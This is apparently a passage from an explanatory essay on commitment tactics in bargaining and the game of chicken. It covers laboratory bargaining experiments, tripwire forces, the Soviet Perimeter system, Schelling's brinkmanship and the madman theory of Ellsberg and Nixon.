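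Being unable to understand a threat can protect a person, provided that the threatener knows this beforehand. But being unable to keep a promise is a disadvantage. If a deal is worth $6 billion to B but A has only an even chance of carrying it out, it is worth $3 billion to B on average, and B will ask for more. Putnam adds that B may pretend to have such doubts in order to ask for more.

Some deals fail because one side cannot make a binding promise. Schelling noted that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because nobody would lend to it otherwise. He also described a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. Both would gain from a promise of silence, but the prisoner may have no way to make the kidnapper believe it.

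## Do people commit when they can, and does it pay?

Schelling's theory predicts that bargainers will give up options, and even turn down free information, if the other side can see them do it. People learn the opposite from everyday life, where options and information are usually worth having. Deutsch and Lewicki's *"Locking-in" Effects during a Game of Chicken* (1970) was an early experiment on the question, but the literature stayed small. When the economist Anders Poulsen wrote up his own experiment in 2007, he knew of only five others on whether people make good strategic moves. In several of the more recent experiments, people bargain over money, and failing to agree takes the place of the crash.

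### Refusing to look

For *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) recruited 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, had 100 points to divide and could later exchange their points for cash. A demanded a number of points, and then B did. If the demands totaled 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Everyone kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round.

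If B sees A's demand, B can do no better than ask for the rest, so A should demand 99 or 100 points. If B can't see it, they are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the natural outcome. In the main version of the experiment, B decided at the start of each round whether to see A's demand. B could not change this decision, and A's screen showed it, so B should refuse to look.

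More than 60% of the Bs looked at first, but fewer than 15% did by the last few rounds. Poulsen's explanation is that people arrived with a habit of treating information as good and needed many rounds to unlearn it.

Two other versions hid B's decision from A, with B deciding before A made a demand in one and afterwards in the other. A hidden refusal cannot influence A, so B should look, and most did.

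| | Share of Bs who looked | B's average points after looking | B's average points after refusing to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees B's decision** | 29.3% | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| **Hidden, B decides before A's demand** | 81.8% | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| **Hidden, B decides after A's demand** | 88.8% | 34.6 | 25.9 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 34.6 for the first row, but only 31.2 fits the total earnings.) The Bs who secretly refused to look did badly because they asked for about 49 points on average, while A expected them to be looking and asked for about 60. A blindfolded driver in chicken has the same problem if the other driver thinks he can see through the blindfold.

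The Bs who looked may have differed from those who refused, so the gap between 31.2 and 46.3 points is only a rough measure of the effect of looking. A fourth version gives a fairer comparison, because every B in it had to see A's demand. Those Bs averaged 34.6 points. Poulsen's figures imply that Bs who had a visible choice of whether to look averaged about 42, including the rounds in which they looked, so having the choice was worth about seven points a round.

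A earned about the same whether or not B looked, averaging 46.1 points against Bs who visibly refused to look and 45.9 against Bs who looked. A demanded more from Bs who looked, about 63 points instead of 50, but some of them responded by demanding more than the remainder, which left both players with nothing. This became more common as A's demand rose above 50. Pairs reached agreement 93% of the time when B refused to look, compared with 76% when B looked.

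Choosing to look also seems to have been worse for B than having to look. A demanded an average of 63.3 points from Bs who had chosen to look and 60.2 from Bs who had to. Poulsen suggests that A took the choice as a sign that B would accept a large demand. A was right to ask for more, because given how the Bs behaved, the most profitable demand was 65 from those who had chosen to look and 60 from those who had to.

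B's refusal to look hardly ever provoked A into making a demand that left no room for agreement. A asked for more than half in only five of the 382 cases in which B refused.

Poulsen also describes an earlier experiment that he ran with Tan, in which one player committed to the smallest offer they would accept and the other chose whether to see that minimum before making an offer. Many of the players making offers refused to see it and offered half. Players set higher minimums when the other player could look, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicts.

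### Committing to a minimum

Chlaß and Miettinen tested binding demands in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. Their 288 participants, students in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds, each with a different partner and €12 to divide. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

One group played the ordinary game. In a second group, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, and in a third, proposer and responder could both announce binding minimums at the same time.

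If players care only about money, the responder in the ordinary game will accept anything, so the proposer can keep the full €12. With a binding minimum, the responder has the advantage instead and can insist on €10, leaving the proposer the €2 that the proposer would get anyway. No responder insisted on that much, and most insisted on €5 or €6. Proposers in the ordinary game showed less restraint, and by the late rounds about 80% of them tried to keep more than half.

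Responders who could commit still earned more than those in the ordinary game, by about €1.24 per round over the whole experiment and about €2.30 or more in the last round. Proposers' earnings in the last round were not statistically significantly lower than in the ordinary game, so the responders' gain came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. In late rounds, almost every pair in the two commitment groups reached agreement, while failures to agree continued in the ordinary game.

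The proposers in the third group committed even though they had nothing to gain by it, which is harder to explain. A proposer could instead wait to see the responder's minimum and then offer exactly that. With practice, nearly everyone in both roles settled on €5 or €6.

A wish for equal shares alone cannot explain these results, since proposers in the ordinary game readily took more than half. Chlaß and Miettinen also considered a model in which people make random mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This model can explain the responders' caution but not the proposers' commitments.

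They found that a theory of reciprocity fits better. In this theory, a person becomes spiteful towards someone who has taken away their chance of an equal share. Suppose that a spiteful person counts each euro the other player gets as a loss of two-thirds of a euro to themselves:

- If a responder insists on €7, a proposer who agrees keeps €5 and values the deal at 5 − (2/3 × 7) = 1/3. Breaking off is worth 2, so the proposer breaks off.
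- If a responder insists on €6, the proposer can still get an equal share, feels no spite, and agrees.
- In the ordinary game, a responder offered €4 values the deal at 4 − (2/3 × 8) = −4/3. Rejecting it is also worth −4/3, because the proposer would still get €2. The responder therefore has no reason to reject it.

A proposer can thus keep €8 in the ordinary game, but a responder who commits cannot safely insist on more than €6. The difference comes from the €2 the proposer gets without a deal. The value of two-thirds fits the data well, but other motives could have produced the same behavior.

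A related explanation is that people care about having equal opportunities as well as equal money. In the ordinary game, a proposer can choose among many divisions while the responder can only accept or reject, so the responder may want compensation for having less choice. A binding minimum narrows the proposer's choices and makes the two more equal. The researchers also tested participants' moral reasoning. In the ordinary game, responders who relied more on ideas of equal rights held out for larger offers, which is consistent with this explanation but is only a correlation.

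### Leaving a way out

Responders in another experiment could choose how binding to make their commitment. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) had each responder name a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. Suppose a responder demands 60 out of 100 and sets the penalty at 30. If the proposer offers 40, the responder gets 10 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the demand is a bluff. With a penalty of 60, the responder would lose money by accepting any offer below the minimum.

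Fewer than 40% of responders set the penalty high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in to those who did. Chen and colleagues tested whether the others wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a firm minimum. They told some responders the proposer's minimum beforehand, and the results suggested that this wasn't the reason. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to choose a partial commitment. Some responders may have been unwilling to press their advantage, like those who could instruct a delegate in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment.

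### Chicken played over time

A team at Nottingham University Business School studied chicken itself, though without a commitment device. In a notice for a talk, *CeDEx workshop* (University of Nottingham, 2010), the team argued that real brinkmanship involves a series of gradual and irreversible decisions, which a single round of chicken leaves out, so they designed an "escalation game" with up to four rounds. In each round, players chose whether to back down or carry on, and the gap between the winner's and the loser's payoffs grew as the game went on. Other volunteers played a single round of chicken with the same payoffs as the final round.

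The University of Nottingham (2011) reported that 37% of players carried on in the single-round game, compared with 79% in the final round of the escalation game. It said these players "crashed", but a crash requires both players to carry on. If players chose independently, about 14% of single-round games and 62% of final rounds would have ended in crashes.

This difference may arise partly because the players most likely to yield had dropped out before the final round. Anyone who reached it had already refused to back down three times. *Escalation Bargaining*, the paper on the experiment, also found that outcomes that both players could have improved on were significantly more frequent than in an equivalent game of chicken. Its model of rational players did not predict this.

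In the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, Swee-Hoon Chuah, one of the researchers, suggests that players grew used to the danger because it increased in small steps. She also thinks that negotiators in a long standoff come to believe they will lose respect if they back down, and recommends bringing in someone new who has nothing to prove.

In *Elicitation effects in a multi-stage bargaining experiment* (Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner, 2013), some volunteers made each decision as it arose, while others wrote a complete plan before being paired with anyone. Those who decided as they went made significantly more of the decisions that lead to failure. A driver who has to write down a rule in advance may therefore choose one that yields more than they would on the road.

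Giving players time to act can also prevent fights. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven studied a game in which players know their own strength but not their opponent's, and can fight, flee or wait. For some payoffs, their theory predicts that weaker players will flee before the others start fighting, so waiting reduces the number of battles. Their experiment supported the main predictions. In the standard game of chicken, both players have the same known payoffs, so waiting cannot reveal which is stronger.

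Players may begin to settle who yields even when no one can commit. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, volunteers played hawk-dove for money, continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When the experimenters matched players within a single population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When they split the same players into two populations and matched across them, play moved clearly towards an asymmetric pattern.

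### From bargaining to chicken

Poulsen's contrast between visible and hidden refusals should also hold in chicken, because it depends only on what A knows. But the effect on the two players together is different, because chicken has no stable compromise.

When bargainers cannot see each other's demands, both can ask for half, and neither gains by asking for more. Drivers who cannot see each other's choices have to guess, and they sometimes crash. When B refuses to look, the drivers' combined payoff falls from 5 to 4, and A's falls from 4 to 2. In Copenhagen, the combined payoff rose from 77 to 92 points, and A's did not fall.

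The restraint that participants showed in Jena is also harder to show in chicken. A bargainer who fears an angry refusal can insist on €6 instead of €10, but a driver can only commit to going straight, which always means trying to make the other driver yield. The only way for a driver to show restraint is not to commit. And two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels will crash, while two bargainers who both commit to half can still reach a deal.

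When two players are dividing 100 points and A demands 65, B loses 35 by refusing out of anger and A loses 65. The more A demands, the less B loses by taking revenge, which gives A a reason to be moderate. In chicken, B's loss depends instead on how bad the crash is. In the standing example, B loses only 1 by taking revenge and refusing to yield, while A loses 4.

Even if one B in four took revenge, A would average 3 by committing, more than the 2 A gets in the mixed equilibrium. If the crash were worse, revenge would hurt B more, so presumably fewer Bs would want it, but it would also take fewer vengeful Bs to deter A.

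The laboratory players also had more practice than most people in a crisis. In Copenhagen, nearly all the Bs refused to look only after many rounds, with the results shown after each. Their behavior at the start, when 60% looked, may be a better guide to a standoff that happens only once. In the first round in Jena, by contrast, responders were already setting minimums well above those in the ordinary game.

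In both experiments, the software provided commitments that were free, irrevocable and, in the main versions, visible to the other player. Poulsen left out the question of how players create such commitments because he wanted to know whether people would use an opportunity they already had.

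## Have burned bridges, tripwire forces and doomsday machines worked?

Without software to make their commitments for them, armies and governments have to find an arrangement that makes giving way impossible or too damaging, and the other side has to notice it. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat. A tripwire force is a small group of soldiers stationed where an attacker would have to kill them, and their deaths would make it harder for their government to stay out of the war. A doomsday machine retaliates automatically, so nobody can decide against retaliation after an attack.

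### Burned bridges

An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot retreat, just as a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel cannot swerve. An enemy who keeps advancing will therefore have to fight.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that burning its bridges helps an army hold its ground but does not help it drive back an enemy, who can stay in place. To make the enemy leave, the army has to commit itself to advancing, which Schelling compares to setting fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows towards the enemy. Likewise, if A parks across a road, B has to decide whether to collide. If B wants A to move, B has to arrange a collision that will happen unless A moves, which is harder.

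The famous cases are poor evidence that burning bridges makes an enemy yield. When Hernán Cortés disabled his ships on the coast of Mexico in 1519, he kept his own men from sailing back to Cuba. That may have made them fight harder, but making one's own troops fight harder is different from persuading an enemy to give way. Commanders who cut off their own retreat and then lost are also less likely to become famous.

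### Tripwire forces

The best-known tripwire force is the Western garrison of up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what so few could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would engage American pride, honor and reputation so deeply that the United States would have to respond.

Unlike an army that has burned its bridge, a government defending with a tripwire force can still back down. The tripwire works only if the soldiers' deaths would make backing down worse for the government than fighting. In the running example, a defender under attack gets 1 by yielding and 0 by crashing, so the deaths would have to reduce the payoff for yielding by more than 1. If a crash were worth −26, they would have to reduce it by more than 27. A few deaths are therefore less likely to make the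 government fight when the war would be worse.

But the worse a war would be for the attacker, the smaller the chance of a response needed to deter an attack. Suppose the attacker gets 3 by leaving things as they are and 4 by attacking without a response. If a response leads to a war worth 0 to the attacker, attacking isn't worthwhile when the chance of a response is above one in four. If the war is worth −26, a chance above one in thirty is enough.

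Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that small deployments do not deter. A government may decide that avenging its soldiers is not worth a war. Even if the government would fight, the attacker may hope to seize the territory before reinforcements arrive. Such a fait accompli can also give the attacker better defensive positions, which makes a counterattack harder.

Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin turned him down, partly because he expected the Americans to interfere. By September, the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops were left. In April 1950, Kim promised to win within days, and Stalin approved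 the attack. He wanted it to succeed before the Americans had time "to come to their senses".

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States sent an army after all. If the Americans still in the South were a tripwire, they failed to deter the attack even though the United States was willing to fight.

Some historians argue that Stalin doubted the United States would fight because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defense perimeter in a January 1950 speech. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and that Stalin continued to worry about American intervention. They do not claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war. Stalin also saw political advantages in a war, such as keeping China from competing for leadership of the communist world.

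The Korean case may not separate the effect of a tripwire from that of a force that can fight. Mastro argues in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* that a deployment is a tripwire because its soldiers are at risk, regardless of how many there are. By that standard, the 20,000 Americans in 1949 could have been a tripwire too. They would have strengthened the South's defenses, but an invasion would also have killed many of them.

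The success of the Berlin garrison is uncertain for a different reason. Soviet and East German records suggest that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev meant to invade West Berlin. According to Reiter and Poast, officials did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter.

The lack of plans does not prove that the garrison had no effect. Soviet officials might have had no invasion plans because they assumed an invasion would mean war. But American nuclear weapons backed the garrison, so the troops may have worked only alongside a threat that most tripwire forces lack.

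American officials did not always want the troops' presence to limit their choices. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they saw that the deaths of American soldiers might draw the country into a war over the city, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely.

There is some statistical evidence that stationing troops on an ally's territory deters attacks. Using data since the Second World War, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found in *Being There* that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American military capabilities was on an ally's territory, and weaker when a larger share was nearby but not on that territory. However, this result doesn't show whether attackers were deterred by the troops' ability to fight or by the risk that killing them would draw the United States into a war.

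### Do casualties compel a response?

The tripwire argument usually assumes that the public will demand a response when its soldiers die. Reiter and Poast give several cases in which it did not. By late October 1941, German attacks on two American destroyers had killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing soldiers there in 1983 and 1993.

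Early survey experiments gave some support to Schelling's view. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more when 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when four pilots had died. But people can disapprove of a president who breaks a promise without wanting a war.

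In a 2021 working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, Musgrave and Ward tested the effect more directly by describing attacks on American troops abroad to survey respondents. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation.

Their later paper, *The tripwire effect* (2023), combined vignette experiments, in which researchers change one detail of a story and compare the answers, with conjoint experiments, in which they vary several features at once to estimate the effect of each. The effect of attacking troops was at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

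Casualties can also turn the public against a war that has already begun. *Losing on the Home Front* compared survey answers that 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan gave at different times relative to soldiers' deaths. The deaths increased demand for withdrawal. This evidence is less direct, because a public tired of a long war might still support a response to a sudden attack.

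The dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) defends small tripwire forces, arguing that nationalism makes their deaths bind a government to its ally. A survey about an imaginary attack may not capture that nationalist reaction, especially if leaders would encourage it. Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's finding that a desire for revenge leads to support for war mainly when leaders activate it with rhetoric. But a leader who wants to avoid war can therefore play down the deaths, so the tripwire does not determine what the government will do.

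Deterrence also depends on what the attacker expects. An attacker may hold back because it wrongly believes that the public will demand war, or attack because it wrongly believes that the public won't. Surveys of Americans cannot show which mistake a foreign government would make.

Ward reported that academics and policy practitioners at a workshop on NATO's forces in the Baltic states doubted that a tripwire could deter Russia cheaply. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. If an attacker can win that quickly, reinforcements may arrive too late even when the public wants to send them.

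Recent American withdrawals have made the dispute practical. In May 2026, the United States announced it would withdraw about 5,000 troops from Germany and canceled the deployment to Poland of a combat team of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers. Foreign Affairs' *The Coming Crisis of NATO Deterrence* (2026) calls this a dangerous bet. The soldiers who remain may be enough to deter an attack if tripwires work, but if Reiter and Poast are right, deterrence depends on whether those soldiers could stop or slow one.

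### Doomsday machines

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn imagined the most extreme commitment device, a machine buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would monitor sensors across the United States and set off the machine if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. American leaders would not have to choose retaliation after such an attack and could not prevent it.

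Kahn used the doomsday machine to test what people wanted from a deterrent. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine did well on most of these criteria but could not be controlled. His main objection was that even a very reliable deterrent might fail, and if this one did, nobody could stop it from killing everyone.

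The Soviet Union built a less extreme system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". It was meant to retaliate with ordinary nuclear missiles if an attack killed the leadership. In Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear weapons scholar Bruce Blair drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. By his account, it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
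2. The station's equipment checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If it detects both, it sends a launch order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets fire themselves and transmit the order to nuclear missiles during a 30-minute flight. The missiles can then launch without their crews.

The Soviets tested the last part on November 13, 1984. A communications rocket relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair wrote that a small team was needed at the radio station for some mechanical steps, but that everything else was automatic.

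Viktor Surikov, one of the Soviet designers, gave a conflicting account in an interview a month before Blair's article appeared. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes of the interview. Surikov said his team had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

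In other accounts, too, a person makes the decision. A 2012 column in West Hawaii Today about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, described a handful of duty officers who might have to decide whether to retaliate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 report in Wired, also described the system as passing launch authority to someone in a bunker. The accounts would be consistent if the Soviets built the communications rockets but kept officers in place of the automatic trigger. In that case, Perimeter moved the decision to retaliate to people who had survived the attack, rather than removing it.

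The United States took a similar approach with less machinery. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity". Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized this mistake with an unannounced Soviet doomsday machine.

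But the system may also have been meant to restrain the Soviets' own leaders. Yarynich and another Soviet source said so in the Wired report quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch missiles on a warning that might be false. Surikov said in his interview that Soviet strategy favored striking first because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond. Perimeter could reduce the pressure to strike first without the Americans knowing about it.

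### Threats that leave something to chance

Kahn's doomsday machine threatens certain disaster, but Schelling saw that a player can often do better by threatening only a risk of disaster for both sides.

Suppose B is going straight and A would otherwise yield, for a payoff of 1. A could instead go straight too and hope that B yields at the last moment. If they crash with probability q and B yields otherwise, A's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q, which is more than 1 as long as q is below 75%. A can't credibly threaten a certain crash, because A would rather yield, but A can credibly run a shared risk for a chance of getting 4.

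But B can do the same calculation and is also willing to bear a risk of up to 75%, so the payoffs give no reason to expect either player to give way first. If a crash were worth −26 to B and still 0 to A, B would bear a risk of only 10%, and A could win by keeping the risk above 10%.

A smaller risk can deter B from going straight in the first place. Suppose both are swerving, for 3 each, and A will keep swerving unless B goes straight. If B does, they will crash with probability r, and otherwise A will yield. B then expects 4 − 4r from going straight, which is less than 3 if r is above 25%. In Schelling's general formula, the risk has to exceed 1/(1 + X), where X is B's loss from a crash divided by B's gain from going straight unopposed, both measured from B's current payoff. Here the loss is 3 and the gain is 1.

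The advantage of threatening a risk is greatest when a crash would be terrible and the threat might fail. For example, A might have misjudged what B wants, or B might never hear the threat. The last two rows of the table show how often a threat can fail before A would do better to yield without making one, for a payoff of 1.

| | Crash worth 0 to both | Crash worth −26 to both |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk A will bear to avoid yielding** | Up to 75% | Up to 10% |
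| **Risk needed to deter B** | Above 25% | Above 3.3% |
| **Failure rate at which threatening a certain crash stops paying** | 67% | 7% |
| **Failure rate at which threatening the smallest sufficient risk stops paying** | 89% | 69% |

A still has a commitment problem. If B goes straight anyway and will not back down, A would rather yield, which is worth 1, than run a 25% risk, which is worth only 0.75 on average. A therefore needs a risk it cannot switch off.

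Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a nuclear war if a particular number comes up. The owner shows the other side that the box will keep running until they comply. Because nobody can stop it before then, the other side gains nothing by waiting to see whether the owner loses their nerve.

The risk on each spin has to be small, because the other side needs time to comply. Schelling compared this to a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. Both could die before the hitchhiker understands the threat. But even a small risk becomes large if the other side holds out. A 1% risk per week adds up to about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year.

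In real crises, the uncertainty can come from false alarms, panic, misunderstood orders or governments that don't fully control their forces. Schelling used this uncertainty to reinterpret tripwires. He pictured the Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the danger of general war growing as the enemy advanced. On this view, the troops could deter an attack without making general war certain.

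He called deliberately creating such a risk "brinkmanship". He pictured the brink as a curved slope rather than a cliff edge where a person can calmly decide whether to jump. The slope gets steeper towards the bottom, and a person can slip while trying to stay up and drag down anyone roped to them.

This theory assumes a real possibility of war that neither side chooses, as contributors to RJISSF, a forum on international security, have pointed out. In most nuclear crises, a person still decides whether to escalate, and two rational leaders who can avoid a war should do so. If accidents are rarer than Schelling thought, the shared risk is also smaller.

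Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) tried to estimate the risk with a model of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Their results suggest that the two countries came very close to the brink of war. The estimate depends on the model's payoffs and probabilities, and nobody can check it against similar crises because the crisis happened only once.

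### Crises that never happened

The historical record is a poor guide to how often deterrence works, because successful deterrence often leaves no trace. Suppose 100 governments would attack a neighbor if nothing stopped them, and tripwire forces deter 90 of them. A historian who studies only attacks will find ten cases, all of them failures of the tripwire. Counting every peaceful border as a success would overstate how often deterrence works, because many governments never intended to attack.

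Comparing places with and without tripwires doesn't solve the problem either. If governments send troops to their most threatened allies, attacks may be more common where there are tripwires, even if each tripwire makes an attack less likely. If governments avoid places where war seems likely, tripwires will appear more effective than they are.

Nuclear brinkmanship is even harder to judge, because no standoff between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war. Schelling made the point that someone who survives a game of Russian roulette should not conclude that it is safe. If each of ten crises had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still be a 60% chance that none would.

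Stalin's refusal in 1949 is valuable evidence because it left a record of an attack that did not happen. Kim needed his permission, so the two had to discuss whether the American troops made an invasion too risky. A leader who can attack without asking an ally may drop the idea without leaving a record.

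## Does a reputation for madness win concessions?

A leader without a tripwire or a doomsday machine may still win a standoff if the other side believes he would rather crash than yield, or doesn't think about crashes at all. Political scientists call this the madman theory. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise to pretend to be mad, but the modern version comes from nuclear strategy, where a sane leader's threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be a disaster for both sides.

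### Ellsberg's lectures

Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out the theory in six public lectures in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, one of those lectures, which the RAND Corporation reprinted (Ellsberg 1968), describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the result or punish. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat of costly punishment plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit (as the house buyer does with his bet), make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler did by actually being irrational.

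*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) explains that another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", distinguished two kinds of useful madness. The first is having unusual payoffs. Suppose that A, in the standing example, values a crash at 2 instead of 0. Going straight then gets A 4 if B swerves and 2 if B doesn't, while swerving gets A only 3 or 1. A will go straight whatever B does, so B gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel first. If B knows this, B's best choice is to swerve.

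The second kind is unpredictability. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Resisting such a blackmailer creates a shared risk of a crash, like the one Schelling described. The highest risk B will accept is 75% if a crash is worth 0, but only 10% if it is worth −26. A 1% risk would make B concede only if a crash were worth about −296 or less. Unpredictability is therefore most useful when a crash would be catastrophic.

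Schelling also argued that rationality can be a handicap in a conflict, citing mental patients who get their way by threatening to harm themselves. But Ellsberg later said that he had never thought the strategy advisable for an American leader, and that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave. At the time, in a letter printed in The Harvard Crimson as *Berlin Revisited*, he insisted that the lectures were an abstract analysis of threats and not a commentary on the news.

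### Nixon and Vietnam

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, recalled in a memoir that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. He wanted American officials to let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

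Nixon probably didn't get the madman theory from Ellsberg, who himself doubted that he was the source. A closer model was Eisenhower's use of nuclear threats during the Korean War, which Nixon called the "Dulles Ploy" after Eisenhower's secretary of state. But according to The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, Stalin's death probably did more than those threats to end the war.

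In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces. He hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate, but the alert did not end the war on American terms. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, report that the Soviets eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it meant. There is some evidence that they thought Nixon wanted them to back off in their border conflict with China.

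The alert was a poor test of whether madness wins concessions, because the Soviets could not have met a demand that they didn't recognize. But it does show a weakness of acting mad. A driver who throws away the steering wheel makes it obvious what the other driver has to do, while strange behavior alone does not. Nixon's secrecy made this worse, because he wanted to frighten the Soviets without alarming American voters and so could not explain the alert in public.

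Ten years earlier, as vice president, Nixon had faced the same tactic from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev's bluster over Berlin impressed him, but he eventually decided that Khrushchev was bluffing about nuclear war. In a study of nuclear threats that McManus cites, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders had all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their threats.

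### How a sane player can imitate an obstinate one

Even a small suspicion that a player is mad can be enough to win him concessions. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). In their model, two people are dividing something of value, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other will never accept less than a fixed demand. A rational player can make the same demand and refuse to move, and for a while the other player can't tell that he is bluffing.

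The same reasoning applies to a slow game of chicken. Suppose A and B are both going straight, and each day there is a 3% chance of a crash, which gives both players 0. If one yields before a crash, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate.

1. If B waits another day instead of yielding, B has a 3% chance of losing the payoff of 1, an average loss of 0.03.
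2. If A yields that day, B gains 3. Waiting is therefore worth the risk only if A's chance of yielding is at least 1%, since 3 × 1% = 0.03.
3. If A's chance of yielding were higher than this, B would always wait, and if it were lower, B would yield at once. In equilibrium it is 1% a day, and the same goes for B.

Each day then carries a 3% risk of a crash and about a 2% chance that one of the players yields, so roughly 60% of these standoffs end in a crash. A rational player averages only 1, the same as it would get by yielding at the start. A smaller daily risk doesn't help, because the players then yield more slowly too.

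The result is very different if one player has a stronger reputation. Suppose the chance that A is obstinate is 1%, but the chance that B is obstinate is only 0.1%. These chances rise slightly each day the players hold out, and A's would reach 100% long before B's. A rational B has no reason to hold out until then, only to yield to someone who will never give way. In equilibrium, B yields at the start about 90% of the time. If B doesn't, the chance that B is obstinate rises tenfold to 1%, the same as A's. A's average payoff is 3.7, and B's is 1.

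With these payoffs, only the ratio between the two reputations affects how often B yields at the start. A 1% chance of madness helps a player against an opponent with a 0.1% chance, but not against an opponent with an equal one. In Abreu and Gul's own model, players can reduce the waste by imitating obstinate people with modest demands, and delay disappears as obstinate people of every kind become very rare. A driver can't make a modest demand, because the only choices are to swerve or go straight.

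Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo (2015) reached a similar conclusion about war. In their model, a crazy leader makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option. They found that a rational leader can sometimes get a better bargain by pretending to be crazy.

A reputation for madness is easy to lose. If a player is known for never yielding, one concession proves he was pretending. An erratic leader can back down without losing his reputation, since nobody expected him to be consistent, but for the same reason his opponents may expect him to back down again.

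### Why give in to a madman?

The obstinate player in these models stops fighting when the other gives way, but a mad leader might not. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only with an implied promise not to shoot if they stop. In Kellogg Insight, the economist Sandeep Baliga likewise argues that if a leader might do something crazy whether or not the other side obeys, the other side may as well do what it likes.

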